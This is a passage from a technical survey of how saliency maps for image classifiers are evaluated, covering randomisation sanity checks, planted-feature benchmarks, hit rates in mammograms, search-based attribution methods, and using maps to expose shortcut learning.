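The evidence is a set of example maps judged by eye, but it shows that Guided Backpropagation depends on the network's weights in some tasks. That doesn't make the method useful for ordinary photographs. If its maps of a trained network and a random one look alike, whatever the reason, the user learns little about the trained network.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two tests. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP do poorly on the randomisation test. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-ranked patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, these methods clearly outperformed the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

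Part of the explanation is that SSIM rewards noise. One factor in its formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore do very well. Plain gradients are noisy, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may be noise.

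Randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can use it, whatever its weights. Strong responses in the lower layers also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues prove that if one group of responses is at least ten times as large as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution to the next unit. In ResNets, connections that skip over a layer carry information past its random weights. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same, and a method whose map changes more is not necessarily better. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to establish whether a method's map responds to the weights, not to rank methods whose maps do.

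The choice of similarity measure can even reverse the conclusion. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that the maps built into a small vision transformer had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with their originals after full randomisation, which suggests almost no change. But the most important 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity can be high even when two maps rank regions in opposite orders, if all the values are positive and of similar size. For example, the made-up maps (1, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.9, 0.8, 1) rank four regions in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.97.

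Some recent methods fail by any of the usual measures. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomized, SplitLRP's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Some similarity was to be expected because the convolutional layers were intact, but a correlation this high means the maps hardly depend on the layers that choose the class.

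### Repaired versions

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages each map over about 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it, to reduce the effect of noise in the map. It also randomises the network from the bottom up. With this averaging, gradient methods did worse than before, and the largest difference in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16.

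Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of individual pixels. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

(complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before.

Complexity here is the entropy of the map's values, which is high when they are spread evenly over many levels. Under this test, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding. A map of random values usually ranked poorly, as it should, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked lower. A weakness of the measure is that entropy ignores where the values are, so a map whose bright areas all moved would score zero if the values themselves stayed the same.

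Hedström and colleagues rated the reliability of the tests on a scale from 0 to 1. Efficient MPRT scored between 0.55 and 0.74 in different settings, and the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, so the improvement is modest. All the saliency methods they tested changed at least somewhat when the weights did, so even Guided Backpropagation passed if the result is treated as a yes or no.

### What passing the test shows

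A method that passes produces maps that depend on the weights. This rules out edge detectors, but it is a low bar. Suppose the four-region classifier had to learn its weights:

S = min(1, w_A × A + w_B × B) + w_C × C + w_D × D.

The learned weights are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, and with every region visible the gradient is (0, 0, 0.5, 0). Replacing the weights with random values of 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.8 changes the gradient to (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, 0.8). The map has changed completely, so the gradient passes the random-network check, even though the original map missed regions A and B. A faulty program that assigned the gradient's values to the regions in reverse order would also pass.

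Grad-CAM also passes the randomisation test, yet it highlighted part of the blind zone in the modified VGG-16. Attackers can alter a map without changing the network's predictions, and the test does not detect this.

### Planting a known answer

Researchers can check whether a map marks the right places only if they already know which places the network relies on. To arrange this, they plant a feature in the images and make it the only way to predict the label.

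A planted feature is a reliable test of a map only if the network uses it. In one experiment in *AttributionLab* (2023), the images had planted objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images but used only the objects at the edge. A faithful map would have left out the central objects, so a benchmark that required both would have marked it wrong. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti therefore distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the model, and argue that explanations should be checked against the model.

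Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, force the network to use the planted feature by making everything else useless:

1. Take photographs of two bird species that are easy to confuse, such as the common tern and Forster's tern, with 1,000 training images of each.
2. Discard the true labels and assign "positive" or "negative" to each photograph at random. The bird now says nothing about the label.
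3. Alter part of every positive image in the same way, with blur, a change of brightness, a shift in colour, noise or a watermark. Leave the negative images alone.
4. Train a ResNet-34 from scratch, and keep it only if it gets more than 95% of the test images right.
5. Make saliency maps, and calculate what share of their total value, ignoring signs, falls inside the altered region.

Without the alteration, a network could only guess. With 200 test images, the chance of guessing 95% of them correctly is less than 1 in 10⁴³, so a network that passes step 4 must use the alteration. The share in step 5 should therefore be close to 100%. For negative images, the same region counts as correct, because the absence of a watermark is also evidence.

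Of 100 networks, 70 passed step 4. Zhou, Booth and colleagues tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on masked images. None came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best. Where the altered region covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed an average of 69% of the map's total value there, compared with 40% for a uniform map. SHAP therefore gave the altered region roughly three times as much value per pixel as the rest of the image, which is useful but far from the right answer.

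The maps often revealed a watermark that was present, but were worse at showing that the network had relied on its absence. Accuracy could rise during training only if the network used the alteration more, so the maps should have assigned more value to the altered region as training went on. Only SHAP did this consistently, and only for watermarks. SHAP was better at finding conspicuous watermarks than faint ones, which are the ones people need the most help finding.

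The 100% standard may be too strict for some of these alterations. A network could detect that part of a photograph is too bright by comparing it with the unaltered part, and then pixels outside the altered region would matter too. This is less plausible for a watermark, where the maps also fell short. Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend testing a saliency method before relying on it, by training a network that has to use a known feature and checking whether the maps reveal that feature.

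A map may mark the planted feature even if the network does not use it. *Feature salience* (2026) compares networks trained on images with watermarks that predicted the label, with watermarks that did not, and with no watermarks. The importance that the maps assigned to the watermark depended far more on the test image than on the training. A watermark has sharp edges, so a method that favours edges will mark it whether or not the network uses it. A dry run should therefore include a second network, trained on images where the planted feature does not predict the label.

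A bright patch can also be correct where the feature is missing. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, trains a network to associate a white square in the corner with cars. On images with the square, the gradient map peaked on it 96% of the time and Grad-CAM 100%. On images without it, Grad-CAM still peaked in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the gradient map. The textbook considers this a strength of Grad-CAM, which is reasonable if the network relies on the corner in every image.

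### Synthetic birds and shapes

*FunnyBirds* (2023) measures the right answer instead of planting it. The dataset has 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented species, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. Because a program draws the birds, it can draw the same bird again without its beak, leaving no hole to fill. The importance of a part is then

f(complete bird) − f(bird without that part).

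This largely solves the problem of the replacement value, but the resulting "ground truth" measures only one property of the network, which is how necessary each part is individually. In the four-region example, it would be (0, 0, 0.5, 0), because A and B can replace each other. A benchmark based on these values would penalise Integrated Gradients for its (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0) and reward the plain gradient.

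In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Each shape could be filled or empty, which made six classes. All six had the same range of backgrounds, so the background could not help the networks tell them apart. The networks classified about 99% of the test images correctly. The correct map marks only the shape. Marking the background is clearly an error, but the networks may not have used the whole shape, since one corner could be enough to rule out a circle.

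Domeniconi and colleagues also used these images, along with FunnyBirds, to check the removal tests. They calculated how closely each test's scores followed the maps' similarity to the correct answer. ROAD was more reliable than average drop, whose scores followed that similarity least closely on both datasets. This fits average drop's failure to detect Fake-CAM.

### Hit rates

For real photographs, researchers often use people's annotations as the correct answer. The hit rate, for example, measures how often a map's peak falls on the annotated object. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) measures it for 13 saliency methods and eight networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The paper counts any peak inside the rectangle around the object as a hit, even if the peak is on the background in a corner.

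A miss can occur because the network relied on the wrong part of the image or because the map misrepresented what the network used. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine a network that detects tumours by a small cross at the bottom of the X-ray. A faithful map would mark the cross and score a miss, because the cross is not the tumour. A method that always marked the most conspicuous lump might score a hit, although the network never used the lump. The hit rate can therefore favour unfaithful maps, especially when the network is poor.

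Comparisons between networks have the same ambiguity. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses annotations to compare networks of different sizes. If a larger network scores no better, its maps may be less faithful, or the network may rely more on the background.

Hit rates also depend on the object's size. If an object fills half the image, a random peak hits it half the time, so a hit rate of 60% would be poor. The same rate would be impressive for an object that covers 2% of the image.

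### Mammograms of dense breasts

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) shows how hard it is to interpret a difference in hit rates. Dense breast tissue can hide tumours because it looks white on a mammogram, as many tumours do. If saliency maps were also less reliable in dense breasts, the patients whose mammograms are hardest to read would get the least reliable explanations.

The study used 1,345 views of breasts with malignant lesions, including 632 views of dense breasts, from a public collection of digitised films in which radiologists had outlined the lesions. Jaheen trained three kinds of convolutional network to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, and made maps only for patients whose images the network had not trained on. A map counted as a hit if its peak fell within 5 millimetres of a malignant lesion. Grad-CAM's peaks hit 44% of the lesions in dense breasts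 and 58% in the others.

Correcting for chance widens the gap slightly, from 14 percentage points to about 15, because the dense breasts were smaller and a random peak would have hit 1.2 points more often in them.

Jaheen also compared how bright the maps were on and off the lesion:

energy lift = log₂(average value inside the lesion / average value in the rest of the breast).

A uniform map scores 0 whatever the size of the lesion, and each additional bit means that the ratio doubles. The gaps between dense and other breasts were as follows, with negative numbers meaning worse maps in dense breasts:

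| Method | Hits per 100 lesions, unadjusted | Hits per 100 lesions, adjusted | Energy lift in bits, unadjusted | Energy lift in bits, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −7.6 | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients | −10.4 | −3.7 | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −12.7 | −6.8 | −1.27 | −0.56 |

The adjusted columns compare similar cases, mainly by accounting for lesion type. In dense breasts, 59% of the malignant views showed calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks), compared with 32% in other breasts. Energy lift was 1.81 bits lower for calcifications than for solid masses, so this 27-point difference produces a gap of about half a bit even if density has no effect of its own. Adjustment removed about half or more of every gap. The remaining gaps in hits were not statistically significant after Jaheen corrected for the number of tests.

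Adjusting for lesion type is debatable. If dense tissue hides masses, doctors will find fewer of them, and calcifications will make up more of the known cancers. Lesion type would then partly result from density, so adjusting for it would hide some of density's real effect. When Jaheen adjusted only for breast size, the angle of the view and signs of which scanner was used, Grad-CAM's gap in energy lift was −0.51 bits.

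Three controls help to locate the source of the unadjusted gaps:

- **A filter with no classifier.** It subtracts a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a lightly blurred one, which brings out small bright spots. Its energy lift was 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so lesions there simply stand out less. All three saliency methods had larger gaps than this, but only occlusion's excess was significant after correction.
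- **Random networks.** With random weights, Grad-CAM showed no gap between dense and other breasts, and neither did Integrated Gradients on the one network tested. The gap therefore depends on what the networks learned. This is a better use of randomisation than ranking methods, because it tests a particular finding.
- **A direct test of reliance on the lesion.** Jaheen filled in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and measured the drop in the malignancy score, then subtracted the average drop from filling in areas of the same shape elsewhere. Filling in the lesion made less difference in dense breasts, both before and after adjustment.

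Unlike the hit rate, the last control separates the network's mistakes from the map's. The networks relied less on the lesions in dense breasts, so some of the maps that missed a lesion probably showed correctly what the network relied on. The networks were also worse at telling malignant from benign lesions in dense breasts, scoring 0.755 compared with 0.820 in the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A removal test based on ROAD showed no significant difference in the maps' faithfulness between the two groups after adjustment.

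Occlusion's adjusted gap in energy lift was statistically significant, but it came mostly from one of the three networks. When Jaheen let the effect of lesion type differ between saliency methods, the gap shrank to about −0.24 bits and was no longer significant. The data also include only lesions that a radiologist had found, so the study cannot show how the maps would behave on cancers that dense tissue hid completely.

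## How gradient maps and selected regions compare

Grad-CAM returns a graded map, greedy search returns a ranking of regions, and TRACE returns an unordered set of regions. The methods also need different kinds of access to the network and very different amounts of computation. The table includes each method's result for the four-region classifier, S = min(1, A + B) + 0.5C.

| Method | Returns | Needs | Passes through the network per image | Four-region classifier |
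|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Graded map | Gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward | C only |
| Grad-CAM | Coarse graded map | Gradients and feature maps | 1 forward, 1 backward | Depends on how the network arranges the calculation |
| Integrated Gradients | Graded map | Gradients | 20–300 forward and backward | A, B and C equally |
| FovEx | Graded map built from fixations | Gradients | About 200 forward and backward, plus restarts | C only, if blurred regions keep a visibility of 0.4 |
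| RISE | Graded map | Outputs | 4,000–8,000 forward | A, B and C equally, if masks show half the image |
| Greedy search, 64 regions | Ranking | Outputs | 2,080 forward for sufficiency alone | A, then C, then B and D tied |
| PhaseWin, 64 regions | Ranking | Outputs | About 1,500–2,200 forward | A, then C |
| TRACE | Set of fixed size | Outputs | About 165 forward | A and C, or B and C |

Most of the differences in the last column arise because the methods compute different things. The plain gradient measures how sensitive the class score is to each pixel, Integrated Gradients divides the change in score from a blank image among the pixels, and the searches in this table look for regions that are sufficient for the network's classification. Grad-CAM doesn't quite fit any of these descriptions, except in networks where its values add up to the class score.

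Greedy search over 64 candidates takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 forward passes per image, one for each remaining candidate at every step. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, it takes about 4,100 because it scores each candidate for both sufficiency and necessity. For 10,000 images, that would be 41 million forward passes, compared with 10,000 forward and 10,000 backward passes for Grad-CAM.

Pass counts don't measure memory use, which matters for large models because a backward pass has to store intermediate results. On the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, TRACE took 15.8 seconds per image and used 7.2 GB of memory. LLaVA-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM for multimodal models, took 11.3 seconds but used 27.1 GB, or 16.0 GB with memory-saving settings. Gradient methods also can't be used if a company provides only a model's outputs.

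### FovEx against Grad-CAM and RISE

Panda and colleagues tested FovEx on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that the network in question had classified correctly. Lower is better for average drop and deletion, and higher is better for insertion:

| Method | ViT-B/16: average drop | Insertion | Deletion | ResNet-50: average drop | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FovEx | 14.0% | 0.840 | 0.240 | 11.8% | 0.374 | 0.151 |
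| Grad-CAM | 40.1% | 0.818 | 0.157 | 21.7% | 0.368 | 0.108 |
| RISE | 15.7% | 0.782 | 0.158 | 11.9% | 0.372 | 0.100 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 29.8% | 0.674 | 0.200 | 86.0% | 0.280 | 0.082 |
| GAE | 86.2% | 0.806 | 0.172 | – | – | – |
| Map for a random class | 80.7% | 0.682 | 0.395 | 61.3% | 0.287 | 0.212 |

FovEx has the best average drop and insertion score on both networks, but its lead over RISE on ResNet-50 is too small to mean much. On ViT-B/16, even a map for a randomly chosen class gets an insertion score of 0.682, so the useful range of scores is narrow. FovEx's lead of 0.022 over Grad-CAM is about a seventh of its lead over the random-class map.

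The large differences in average drop are also less impressive than they look, because a map with low values over most of the image darkens the picture that the network receives, even if it ranks the pixels well. This probably explains why GAE has the worst average drop on ViT-B/16 but a good insertion score. FovEx's wide blobs keep more of the picture visible, and when Panda and colleagues made the blobs even wider, average drop improved further.

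Panda and colleagues attribute FovEx's poor deletion scores to what it searches for. FovEx looks for places that preserve the classification when they are sharp, and removing those places may not do the most damage. Redundant evidence would have this effect, as it does with A and B. But this explanation may be incomplete, because FovEx did slightly better than Grad-CAM on deletion (0.089 against 0.091) for a differently trained version of ViT-B/16.

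Insertion and deletion often disagree in this way. *EvalAttAI* (2023) reports that methods that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, and the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) finds that ROAR and ROAD produce different rankings again. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022), a random map did quite well on deletion, which suggests that the test could not distinguish good maps from bad ones on those datasets.

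### Search against gradient baselines

The gaps are much larger when the alternative to a gradient map is a search. Gu and colleagues divided ImageNet photographs into 64 regions and compared several methods on an ordinary ResNet-101 and on a convolutional version of CLIP. These are the results for correctly classified photographs:

| Method | ResNet-101: insertion | Deletion | CLIP: insertion | Deletion |
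|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.466 | 0.375 | 0.339 | 0.210 |
| IGOS++ (a mask optimised with integrated gradients) | 0.484 | 0.356 | 0.259 | 0.193 |
| RISE | 0.622 | 0.248 | 0.450 | 0.111 |
| PhaseWin | 0.804 | 0.148 | 0.569 | 0.050 |
| Greedy search | 0.841 | 0.130 | 0.668 | 0.046 |
| TRACE, then greedy search | 0.848 | 0.142 | 0.685 | 0.072 |

PhaseWin needed 1,750 runs per image on ResNet-101, compared with 4,080 for greedy search. Starting greedy search from TRACE's set took 3,730.

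The searches lead by even more when the network is wrong. In *PhaseWin*, Gu and colleagues took photographs that ResNet-101 had misclassified and looked for evidence of the true class. Greedy search had an insertion score of 0.436, compared with 0.146 for RISE and 0.090 for the plain gradient.

However, the gradient baselines are not the strongest available. Neither paper includes Grad-CAM in its classifier comparisons, and the plain gradient poorly predicts the effect of large changes. A better gradient method narrows the gap with greedy search but doesn't close it. On a transformer version of CLIP, *PhaseWin* includes Grad-ECLIP, a gradient method designed for such models. Its insertion score was 0.649, slightly above RISE's 0.636 but well below the 0.824 for greedy search. Grad-CAM does appear in the object-detection tests, where it scored 0.244 on one benchmark, compared with 0.520 for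 greedy search with 50 regions.

On multimodal models the baselines are weaker still. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, the scores were:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.765 | 0.774 |
| IGOS++ | 0.775 | 0.754 |
| Greedy search | 0.930 | 0.371 |
| TRACE, then greedy search | 0.935 | 0.367 |

If both tests use the same replacement value, a random ranking scores the same on insertion and deletion, on average. LLaVA-CAM's two scores are almost equal, so its ranking may be little better than random. The pattern is the same on LLaVA-v1.5-7B. These results are good evidence that search finds regions that control the answer, but they don't show how search would compare with a gradient method that works well on such models.

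### What the repair rates measure

Gu and colleagues also report that TRACE's masks "repaired" 94.44% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's wrong answers on RePOPE and 96.00% of LLaVA-v1.5-7B's. Each mask showed the model only 10 of the 64 regions, and the models were unchanged.

TRACE tries about 160 masks and keeps the one that gives the correct answer the highest probability, so Gu and colleagues' description of this as a single intervention is true only of the final mask. A rate of 94% therefore means that a search guided by the correct answer can nearly always find a small part of the picture that produces that answer.

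For the other methods in the comparison, a wrong answer instead counted as repaired if the model gave the right answer at any point while regions were being restored in order. By that rule, greedy search repaired 99.3% of wrong answers for both models. LLaVA-CAM repaired about 70%, even though its ranking may be close to random. Many of these wrong answers therefore seem to change easily when part of the picture is missing.

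A useful control would be to run TRACE on questions the model had answered correctly, with the wrong answer as the target. If TRACE could turn most of those correct answers into errors, the high repair rates would mainly show that the models' answers are easy to change. If it rarely could, that would support the view that the masks remove whatever misled the model.

### Are the searches tested on what they optimise?

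The insertion and deletion tests hide and reveal the same regions as greedy search, use the same replacement value, and record the same output. A search for sufficient regions computes every point on its insertion curve before the test begins. A high score may therefore show only that the search works, which is the circularity objection.

Some of Gu and colleagues' own results support it. TRACE optimises sufficiency alone, while their greedy search also optimises necessity. Starting from TRACE's set improved insertion but worsened deletion on both classifiers in the table. Each search did better on the test closer to its own objective.

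*PhaseWin* also reports μ-fidelity, which hides random groups of regions and measures how well a map's values predict the drop in the model's score. On the transformer version of CLIP, the plain gradient scored 0.188 and greedy search 0.174, although the gradient's insertion score was about half that of greedy search. The difference in μ-fidelity is small, and greedy search was marginally ahead on the convolutional version. The test may also be unfair to greedy search, because a ranking doesn't naturally provide the values that μ-fidelity requires. Still, greedy search's large lead on insertion probably depends partly on the choice of test, since μ-fidelity also removes regions and shows no such lead.

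Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) reply in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that if faithfulness means that the marked pixels control the output, and the two curves measure this, then optimising the curves is the principled way to make a map. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to make maps this way. Each training step draws a random number k, shows the original network only the k highest-ranked pixels in the map, and adjusts the map to bring the output closer to the original output. The insertion area is an average over all values of k, so random draws can estimate it without calculating the whole curve. After training, making a map takes one run of the second network. The original network stays frozen, so it can't learn a code from the selection as L2X's predictor did.

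The reply is right that if ten regions restore the network's answer, that is a fact about the network, however the search found them. But a good curve doesn't guarantee the best set of every size. Møller and colleagues prove that the best ranking gives the best set at every size if each best set contains the next smaller one. This condition fails for the regions P, Q and R, on which greedy search failed, because the best pair, Q and R, doesn't contain the best single region, P.

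It is harder to tell whether the network uses the same evidence when it has the whole image. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, tested this with EQO, a method that uses gradients to optimise the insertion curve directly. EQO had the highest insertion score on every network they tried, but its maps were fragmented and noisy. It could even get the network to predict the target class from an all-black image, presumably because the mask's pattern itself acted as evidence.

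They then checked whether the high scores depended on the internal features behind the original prediction:

1. Run the network on the complete image and switch off its late feature maps one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowers the class probability most. Stop when the probability has fallen below half its original value.
2. Keep those feature maps switched off and repeat the insertion test.
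3. Divide the new insertion area by the original one. This ratio is called ρ.

For EQO on convolutional networks, ρ was between 0.79 and 0.82, so about 80% of the insertion score remained, even though the same change had more than halved the class probability for the complete image. The network must therefore have relied largely on other features to identify the class in the partly revealed images. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. They reduced it with ClipGrad, which blocks any optimisation step that would move the network's internal values further from those for the original image, but this also lowered the insertion score somewhat.

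This test can distinguish between the two views. If greedy search and TRACE find the evidence behind the original prediction, switching off the features that supported it should sharply lower their insertion scores. If they instead exploit how the network reacts to masked images, much of the score should remain. They may well do better than EQO, because 64 solid regions offer far fewer ways to build a misleading pattern than thousands of adjustable pixels.

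Ra-NEM's other checks are less decisive because a rerouted map could pass them all. Møller and colleagues report that its maps are stable, pass the randomisation test, and do well on a test of how few pixels have to be deleted. Optimising the curves may be harmless, though, when the removed pixels don't confuse the network. In a synthetic test from *AttributionLab* where the right answer is known, ranking the methods by insertion and deletion gave nearly the same order as ranking them against that answer.

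A simpler check, which needs only the network's outputs, is to choose regions using one replacement value, such as blur, and test them using another, such as filling in from neighbouring pixels. A search that exploited the first replacement should then lose much of its advantage. Switching to a different kind of test does not fully solve the problem, because people can optimise for any test. For example, *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* proposes a measure called soundness, which roughly means that a method should not produce convincing evidence for a wrong label. The paper's own method scored much better on soundness once it returned the same mask for every label.

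### Are sharper maps more faithful?

A map's sharpness is a poor guide to its faithfulness. EQO's grainy maps had the best insertion scores but depended on the wrong features. Maps that look cleaner can also be worse. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) compares ways of removing noise from maps of a network's hidden layers. One method raised the insertion score by 2%, averaged over several ImageNet networks. Another made both scores worse, lowering insertion by 7% and raising deletion by 44%.

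Higher resolution has mixed results too. *Poly-CAM* (2022) combines early and late layers to get a finer map than Grad-CAM's, and Eshghi and colleagues describe its insertion and deletion scores as competitive. They also warn that high resolution can amplify noise when a method is not specific enough to the class. *Poly-CAM* recommends judging the maps by eye as the final standard, because removal tests create unusual images. The concern about the images is fair, but looking at a map can only show whether it is plausible.

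### Choosing a method

For many uses, Grad-CAM with a few checks is a reasonable start. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) used it to check whether a small network relied on the signer's hand or on the background, and added deletion and insertion curves and a randomisation test. A search is worth the extra computation when someone needs to know exactly which regions are enough for the prediction, or has access only to the network's outputs.

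| Question | Method | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Would a slight change here alter the score? | Plain gradient | Make the change and run the network again |
| Roughly where is the evidence for this class, across many images? | Grad-CAM, or HiResCAM if the network ends in one fully connected layer | Randomise the weights, and compare deletion with random blocks of the same size |
| How much of the score does each part account for, compared with a blank image? | Integrated Gradients | Confirm that the values add up, and repeat with another baseline |
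| Which few regions are enough for this answer? | TRACE, or greedy search for sufficiency | Test with another replacement value, and search again without the chosen regions to find alternatives |
| Which regions does the answer depend on? | Occlusion of single regions and groups, or a search for necessity | Fill the gaps realistically or mask attention, and compare with removing random regions |
| Where does fine detail matter? | FovEx | Report the score of the fully blurred image, and compare with random fixations |
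| Does the network use one particular feature, such as a watermark? | Add or remove the feature directly | Make a similar edit elsewhere in the image |

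## Using maps to find shortcuts, catch errors and train models

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task, like the watermark on the zebra photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known case of a saliency map exposing one. The paper compares two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises local image patterns with statistics. Both recognised horses well, but LRP maps showed that they relied on different parts of the image. The neural network's maps marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's marked a tag in the lower left corner that gave the photograph's source. About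 a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

They then edited the images to test whether the tag mattered. Cutting it out greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag the map had highlighted.

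The neural network also had a shortcut, which the researchers missed when they looked through maps for all 20 classes. They found it with SpRAy, a program that groups similar maps so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of maps. One group of aeroplane maps highlighted the borders of the picture. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* also summarises maps over many images, using tables organised by type of image segment. These tables revealed shortcuts that were present in only a small fraction of the images.

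### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Someone who already suspects that a network relies on a hospital tag can choose images that contain the tag and check whether the map marks it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether maps also help people who don't know which shortcut to look for. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds, after adding a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if none of the three shortcuts moved more than 10%.

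They measured how similar the maps were with SSIM, the index that researchers also use in randomisation tests. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
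| Shortcut network and normal network, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps mark a tag that the network relies on. But the values in the second row are not much lower, even though the normal networks did not rely on the tag, so a bright tag on a map is weak evidence of a shortcut.

The third row describes a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary images. For three of the methods, the maps of the two networks were not very similar. This difference is little help in practice, because the user usually has no normal network to compare with, and the map cannot mark a tag that isn't in the image. When the shortcut was a blurred background, no method revealed it reliably, even on images with the blur.

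*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts after all. But it compares explanations of networks with and without a shortcut, and someone who has only one network could still miss a difference that this comparison reveals.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and the researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts. The median answers were:

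| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The SmoothGrad maps made people more cautious about the shortcut network, but the median rating fell only from 4 to the neutral 3. Only TCAV led people to reject the network, and only if they had been warned. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects a class score.

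### A retest of the watermark story

*Feature salience* also retests the horse-tag story, since one of its five methods was LRP with the settings that Lapuschkin and colleagues used. It trained three sets of networks on photographs of dogs and cats. For the first set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark, for the second, half of each did, and for the third, none did. The maps marked watermarks largely regardless of which photographs the networks had learned from.

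The first set clearly used the watermark. Its score for telling cats from dogs fell from 0.92 to 0.79 (0.5 is chance) when the watermark stopped predicting the animal. Yet on watermarked test images, the maps for all three sets gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance per pixel. Across the first two sets, whether the test image had a watermark explained 61% to 70% of the variation in that area's importance. Whether the watermark had predicted the label during training explained only 2% or 3%.

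The maps may be partly faithful. Those for the third set of networks gave watermarks the most importance, and these networks did slightly worse on watermarked images, so the unfamiliar marks evidently affected their output. The second set was about equally accurate with and without watermarks, but a network may have to detect a watermark to discount it.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with the colour values reversed, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones had low values. The pictures were the same and the new networks were about as accurate. But with two of the methods, a version of LRP and a gradient-based version of SHAP, adding a watermark now lowered the importance of the area instead of raising it. These methods apparently respond to the size of the stored numbers, much as gradient times input does. This problem does not undermine the discovery of the horse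 tag, because Lapuschkin and colleagues also removed the tag and pasted it elsewhere.

A shortcut can also cause mistakes on images that don't contain it. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, a network had learned to associate a red patch with sheep, and it classified a sheep without the patch as a cow. Grad-CAM could not mark the missing patch. The researchers traced the mistake to the patch by identifying the training images that most influenced the mistake, and then the pixels that mattered most in those images.

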